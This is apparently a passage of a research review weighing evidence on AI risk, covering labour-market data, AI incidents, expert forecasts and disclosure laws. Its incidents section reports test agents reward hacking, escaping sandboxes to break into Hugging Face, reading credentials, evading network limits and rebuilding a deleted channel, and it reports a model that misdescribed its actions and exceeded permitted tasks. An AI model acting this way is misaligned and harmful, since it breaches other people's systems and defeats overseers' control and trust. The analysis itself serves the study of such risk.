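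Hiring can fall sharply without a large fall in employment if fewer people leave their jobs. In France, the number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23% for young people in the most exposed jobs. Suppose a group of firms with 1,000 young employees used to hire 300 and lose 300 each year. If hiring fell by 28% and departures by 23%, they would hire 216 and lose 231. Their young workforce would shrink by only 1.5% a year, but there would be 84 fewer openings for young applicants.

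The Banque de France also surveyed about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively in early 2026. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that hiring of young people had been weaker at these firms than at others since late 2022, but that the firms' total employment hadn't fallen significantly by comparison. The survey measured AI use only after the gap in hiring had opened, so the researchers don't claim that AI caused it.

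In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have overhired. The age group starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers in casual jobs, which could hide a problem among graduates. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019 it has become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed jobs than in others. That comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it can't isolate AI's effect.

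None of the three countries shows a broad rise in people leaving or losing exposed jobs. If AI is affecting employment, it is mostly by reducing hiring, which hurts people who don't yet have a job. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

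### More code, but fewer finished products

Programmers leave detailed records of their work, which makes it easier to measure how AI affects their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, or proposed changes to the code. By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 a month, up 109% from 21.2.

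To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the true effect could be smaller. The gain averaged about 22% over all the months after developers started using AI. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level.

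The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews became much more common. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though that figure leaves out faults nobody noticed. The company cut back on human checking because people couldn't keep up, much as the argument for gradual loss of control predicts.

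In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra code becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

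Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, that gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, X is code and H is human effort. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The gains could become much larger if AI took over the human steps too, as it has begun to do with reviews.

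Even the extra releases may not be worth much to users. Three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied had clear increases in new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be greater.

### The falling share of income going to workers

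Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by spending on AI infrastructure. Building data centres adds to output before anyone uses them, so fast growth isn't evidence that AI has made workers more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

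Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. The official labour share, which is defined differently, was 52.8% in the second quarter. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* puts the average official share for the decade so far at about 55.6%.

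Employees' share of income peaked at about 58% in 1970 and was falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started this decline. Economists also point to cheaper computing, competition from abroad, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms. Corporate profits reached 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. If pay is $52 out of every $100 of income and profits rise by $5, workers' share falls to 49.5% even though nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Some corporate profits come from selling AI chips, so AI can lower the labour share without replacing any workers.

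The missing jobs for young people are too few to explain the recent fall in the labour share of national income. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them had jobs exposed to AI in November 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% employment gap, the missing workers would be only about 1% of all employees. At average pay they would earn about half a percent of national income, and young people usually earn less than average. The official labour share is 2.8 percentage points below its average for the decade.

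Since the end of 2000, American output per hour has risen by 66% and real hourly pay by 25%, though some of that gap comes from using different measures of inflation. But BLS (2026) reported that real hourly pay fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, despite growth in output.

### Which predictions the data can test

Total employment in the most exposed jobs has grown, so it is unlikely that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. This is consistent with Restrepo and with Growiec and his co-authors, who expect people to remain valuable as long as some essential work still needs them. The software studies fit that prediction, because the need for people to review and release code now limits output.

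Both models also imply that pay could rise for people who do this scarce work. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. That counts somewhat against the prediction, but their figures leave out bonuses and company shares, a large part of some programmers' pay, and employers may be slow to change salaries. The evidence against the models would be stronger if experienced workers remained a bottleneck for years and their total pay still didn't rise.

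Acemoglu forecasts that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.07% a year, which is far too small to detect in national figures because output per hour normally varies by much more. Growth of 4.3% also doesn't refute models in which transformative AI brings growth of 30%, because AI doesn't yet do all the work those models require.

The most worrying prediction, that workers' share of income will fall towards zero, is also untested. Stable employment today is weak evidence against it, because the fall would come only at the end of automation. The hiring gap spreading to experienced workers might be an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could detect this quickly because they now update their main results every month.

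## Incidents and company records

Payroll records cover millions of workers whether or not anything goes wrong. Records of dangerous AI behaviour are patchier, because they consist mostly of cases that a company noticed, investigated and decided to publish. But unlike staged experiments, they show how AI systems behaved in real use or close to it.

### Flaws in software and in a signature scheme

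When Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software by itself. Anthropic's later paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the model found on cryptographic methods. The first weakens HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The second improves the best known attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

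The attacks on HAWK and AES cost about $100,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, and the HAWK attack took 60 hours and halved the scheme's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles the work of breaking a scheme. Halving 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, which amounts to only 8 to 10 bits. It also works on a version of the cipher with seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has at least ten.

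Neither attack affects a system in use, so no harm followed. The evidence is unusually good because other cryptographers can check the attacks. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, although they had a strong interest in defending it.

The case supports premise 1, that companies will build advanced AI, because HAWK had survived two years of expert review. It also makes attacks by small groups more plausible, since many criminal groups could afford $100,000. They would still need access to a model this capable, but open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on cyberattacks. However, defenders learned about the flaw before anyone relied on HAWK.

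### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had relaxed their usual safeguards and run them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no general internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found a way out, shared it on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

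The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had rewarded some agents for getting answers by unintended means. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but many kept attacking because they wrongly inferred that the grader would check how they had found it. At least one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as arguably unauthorised but put finding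 the solution first.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling the models "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Khlaaf's view that people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the AI was told to do. This describes the cause fairly, but the argument for a sudden loss of control depends only on training that produces unintended goals. OpenAI compares the case to the boat-racing program that circled for points. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system like that to prove useless before it became dangerous, but this one got through the defences of two companies.

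Some agents also stopped working on their own problems and gathered access and credentials that might help the group, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But they got in each other's way and left their reasoning where investigators could read it, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incident was a deviation or, at worst, a bounded loss of control.

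The incident is stronger evidence for premise 3, that developers can't yet reliably prevent such harms. Agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May. One OpenAI team noticed in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's repairs happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon rebuilt it. OpenAI understood what was happening only after another alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The secrets the agents read included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring, so a single failure put several safeguards at risk.

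Outsiders have examined this case more closely than most others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes reconstructing the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published their own report on the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's monitoring seems to have improved since. On 20 September another model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alarm went off after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training about two and a half hours later. In the earlier case, OpenAI began stopping the tests almost ten weeks after the first message.

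### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

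Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. This improvement and the faults may be connected, because a model that rarely gives up is more likely to push past a limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely gave up either. This supports the claim in premise 3 that greater capability won't by itself make AI safe.

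No harm followed, and OpenAI gave up a launch, which counts somewhat against premise 4, that market incentives won't close the gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the July incident. But OpenAI had reasons besides conscience to be careful, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it in August over that incident. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

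Outsiders can't judge how strict OpenAI's standard was. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but nobody has publicly named the evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install. So OpenAI doesn't hold back every model that does worse than an older one on a safety test.

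### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had technology outages. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The timing raised suspicions of AI attacks. According to the Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

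Clusters like this can happen by chance, and people notice them but overlook the ordinary weeks. If major outages occur independently at an average of one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%.

AI did contribute indirectly. Organisations are rushing to fix software flaws that AI has found, and rushed fixes can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such fixes. The case therefore does not support fears of AI attacks, but it shows that AI can cause problems for defenders even when nobody attacks them. Most of the evidence comes from the affected organisations, which might prefer not to admit to an attack, although it would be hard for all of them to hide one.

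### How much research AI does

How much AI helps to build better AI matters for premise 1 and for the argument that AI could improve too quickly for people to correct it. OpenAI and METR have both tried to measure this, but their figures measure different things.

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October | Estimated share of tasks given to agents that they completed unaided |
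| OpenAI, tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same, for longer tasks |
| OpenAI, agents' working time | 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October | Time agents spent running, whether or not the work was useful |
| METR, Anthropic's test scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Progress on well-specified tests |
| METR, polls of Anthropic's staff | About 12 times as productive | Employees' own estimates of their output |

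The 46% covers only work that researchers hand over to agents, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports the company's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. In October, agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for serving models. If they did only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

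People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said a person came up with the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

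METR's study of Anthropic is more independent, since METR takes no payment for such work, though companies do give it access to their models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they roughly estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. But the tests cover work that is easy to check, so they may exaggerate the acceleration. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

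METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even accurate answers wouldn't imply that the company was moving 12 times as fast. If AI made people 12 times faster at half of a project and no faster at the rest, the whole project would go only 1.8 times as fast.

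A doubled pace doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, because later improvements may be harder to find. METR found no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

### What the published cases leave out

Companies decide most of what outsiders learn. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration in its AI development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing the causes of the speedup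 could help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, given what Armstrong and colleagues found about races in which teams know each other's capability, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's lead.

The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began to review its models' past activity on the internet. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It still had months of work left on about 50 petabytes of data. Most of these cases would have stayed unknown if Hugging Face hadn't caught the intruders. A company that never searched its records would appear safer than OpenAI, so incident-reporting rules should not punish the companies that search hardest.

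Near misses are even harder to count. An agent's failed escape attempt may never be investigated, and a company has little reason to publish an attempt that harmed nobody. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own models' attacks on real systems only in the weeks after the Hugging Face case. Other companies' models may have carried out similar attacks without anyone noticing.

The published cases also don't show how many times something could have gone wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the institute had run Mythos 5 ten times as often as Sol, Mythos 5 would have had the lower rate.

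### From small incidents to an existential one

Even a complete record of small incidents wouldn't reveal the probability of an existential catastrophe. Suppose that there are N serious incidents a year, and that each has an independent chance q of leading to one. The yearly risk is then

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With 100 incidents a year, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if each incident has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one, but about 10% if that chance is one in a thousand. The number of incidents is very weak evidence of the chance per incident. If none of the 100 leads to catastrophe, the usual statistical test (at 95% confidence) rules out only chances above about 3% per incident, and a 3% chance would mean a yearly risk of about 95%. No record that people can see will include an extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

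Published AI incidents are less useful for estimating the risk of an existential catastrophe than small earthquakes are for estimating how often large ones happen, because the same process causes small and large earthquakes. An existential catastrophe would take more than a larger version of the Hugging Face break-in. The AI would have to keep its access after people noticed, overcome their attempts to stop it and prevent any recovery. None of the published incidents tested whether a model could do these things. The value of q also changes as models become more capable and companies repair their safeguards, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's.

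Researchers can still use incidents to measure the early steps of such a catastrophe, including how often agents escape a sandbox and how long they go unnoticed. If agents escaped in 1% of tests and staff missed 10% of the escapes, an unnoticed escape would happen about once in 1,000 tests. The later steps have never happened, so any estimate of their probability has to come from theory or judgment.

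## Surveys and forecasts

Several groups of researchers have asked experts to estimate the chances of outcomes that nobody has observed. Their surveys differ in their definition of catastrophe, time horizon and choice of respondents, so estimates that seem to conflict often measure different things.

### A ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, ranging from loss of privacy to misaligned systems. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

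For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and a pragmatic mitigations scenario, in which they take cost-effective measures.

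Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows some of the highest estimates.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

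With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Experts expected mitigations to cut the risk from racing by more than half but the risk from power centralisation by only about two fifths, so they seem to think concentrated power is harder to prevent. These estimates don't show that any particular rule would work, because Saeri and colleagues let each expert imagine the mitigations.

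A catastrophe in this study means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The financial threshold is by far the easiest to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to nearly $105 billion in the United States alone, although AI would account for only some of it.

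The 18 probabilities also can't be combined into one, because the risks overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of catastrophe from each would mean an 85% chance of at least one.

The experts may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey, and experts rated only the risks they specialised in. Suppose 60 of 100 experts put a risk at 2% and the other 40 put it at 20%, so the median is 2%. If the worried 40 are twice as likely to reply, they make up 57% of the replies and the median becomes 20%. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff were on the panel, though two people could hardly change the averages.

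### Estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, known as LEAP, of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute had worried experts and sceptics debate at length.

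In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as one in that survey.

| Respondents | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
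| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | None given | Median about 50% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Worried experts in the debate | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the debate | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

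According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster in the tournament estimated a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, and the median expert estimated 6%.

The choice of average makes a large difference. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14.5%. A few very worried people can therefore account for much of the gap between the AI researchers' median and mean. However, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8% to 51.4% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

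The time horizon affects estimates more in some surveys than in others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean estimate of 14.4% among AI researchers when the question specified the next 100 years, only slightly lower than when it gave no deadline. But the estimate LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress was twice as high for 2100 (10%) as for 2050 (5%).

Lowering the threshold has a much larger effect. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies an overall probability of roughly 16% by then. That is less than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower. The Delphi panel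 may be more pessimistic, or its members may have counted slow damage that LEAP's question about a single event leaves out.

Estimates of extinction risk also leave out lasting dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe too. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert in LEAP gives about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast doesn't cover whether those countries could return to democracy.

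Well-known individuals often give higher figures, and seldom say exactly what they are estimating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a civilisation-wide catastrophe, which could include a disaster that most people survive, and Bengio's estimate of 20% for a catastrophic outcome. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50% for human extinction, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Klainerman also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept that figure and still think extinction unlikely.

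### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of about 2%.

They also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, economists expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

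An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing at the 30% that Growiec and Prettner assume for transformative AI doubles in less than three. Part of the difference may be that AI in the respondents' scenario surpasses people at most tasks but not all, and in the models of wages and growth the remaining tasks limit the gains from the others. The respondents were also told that regulation and slow adoption could delay the use of capable systems.

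Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

The groups also favour different remedies. Among economists, 71.8% support retraining for workers affected by AI, but only 37.4% support a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supports all three. Economists who expect 10 million jobs to be lost over 25 years have less reason to want a basic income than people who expect most work to disappear.

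### What the public wants

After the US elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cited polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

The public gave LEAP's harm event a 35% chance, far below the experts' 62%, so a higher estimate of the risk doesn't explain why people want slower progress. They may expect fewer benefits, or have other reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public thought AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Two thirds of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and experts largely agreed.

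Polls like these are good evidence that safety rules would be popular, but not that the rules would work. It's also easy for people to support slower development in a poll if they aren't told how much slower it would be or what they would have to give up.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in time. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

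Forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended current trends.

Later forecasts about AI have also gone out of date quickly. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

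Some forecasts depend on the rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. Reynolds reports in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that in 2025 both experts and superforecasters on LEAP gave about a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2030. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. But LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Some of the forecasts may therefore reflect how quickly people expected the institute to act more than how quickly they expected AI to progress.

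Prominent people have tended to make the opposite error. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the public predictions it tracks, and only one had come true (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Elon Musk, for example, had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most high-profile predictions, so this record is a poor guide to how well industry insiders forecast in general.

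These results don't show whose estimate of extinction to trust. In the tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future were no more or less worried about the distant future. The evidence of superforecasters' skill also covers periods much shorter than the more than 26,000 days until 2100. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

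### Using the probabilities

The disagreement is large enough to matter for policy. In Jones's simplified formula, spending to reduce extinction risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above about a third of 1%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is below that threshold, and the tournament experts' 3% is far above it. Debate between worried experts and sceptics hardly changed either side's mind. The best test they could find that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

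Comparisons between estimates from the same people are more useful than the absolute numbers. If an expert overestimates every risk by a factor of three, the ratio between their estimates for slow and rapid progress is still right. LEAP's experts think a global AI catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and someone who rejects both numbers could still accept that ratio.

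Forecasters can compare safeguards in the same way. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters how the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would change if language models gained certain abilities, and if developers or governments took particular precautions. AI may eventually make such studies cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

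Experts can also agree on which risks are worst without agreeing on how likely they are. One might put weapons, concentrated power and false information at 20%, 10% and 5%, while another ranks them in the same order but puts them at 2%, 1% and 0.5%. This can happen because some uncertainties, such as how fast AI will improve and how well governments will respond, raise or lower many risks together. Experts also have no record of past AI catastrophes to bring their estimates closer together. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

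Agreement on the ranking is fairly loose. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the Delphi study's five-point severity scale. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, but it appeared on only 26.8% of lists. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%.

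## Transparency laws in operation

Most of what outsiders know about recent AI incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to disclose some information about the dangers of their models. New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union's rules have applied since August 2025.

### Why legislators started with disclosure

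Developers run the tests, keep the logs and employ many of the people who can interpret them, so a government that writes detailed safety rules has to guess which dangers will matter. Rules written in 2023 might have focused on what chatbots tell the public, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A disclosure law avoids the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and too late. It does little harm if it focuses on the wrong danger, and it can provide evidence for a better law later.

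*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. The Carnegie Endowment's fullest study of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Three contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports, so the contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

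People who distrust regulation can also support disclosure. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues that detailed government rules on frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solve. He would require developers to choose their own safeguards and publish them.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and an emergency "kill switch". A year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a compromise. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that copied what companies already did became law.

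### What the laws require

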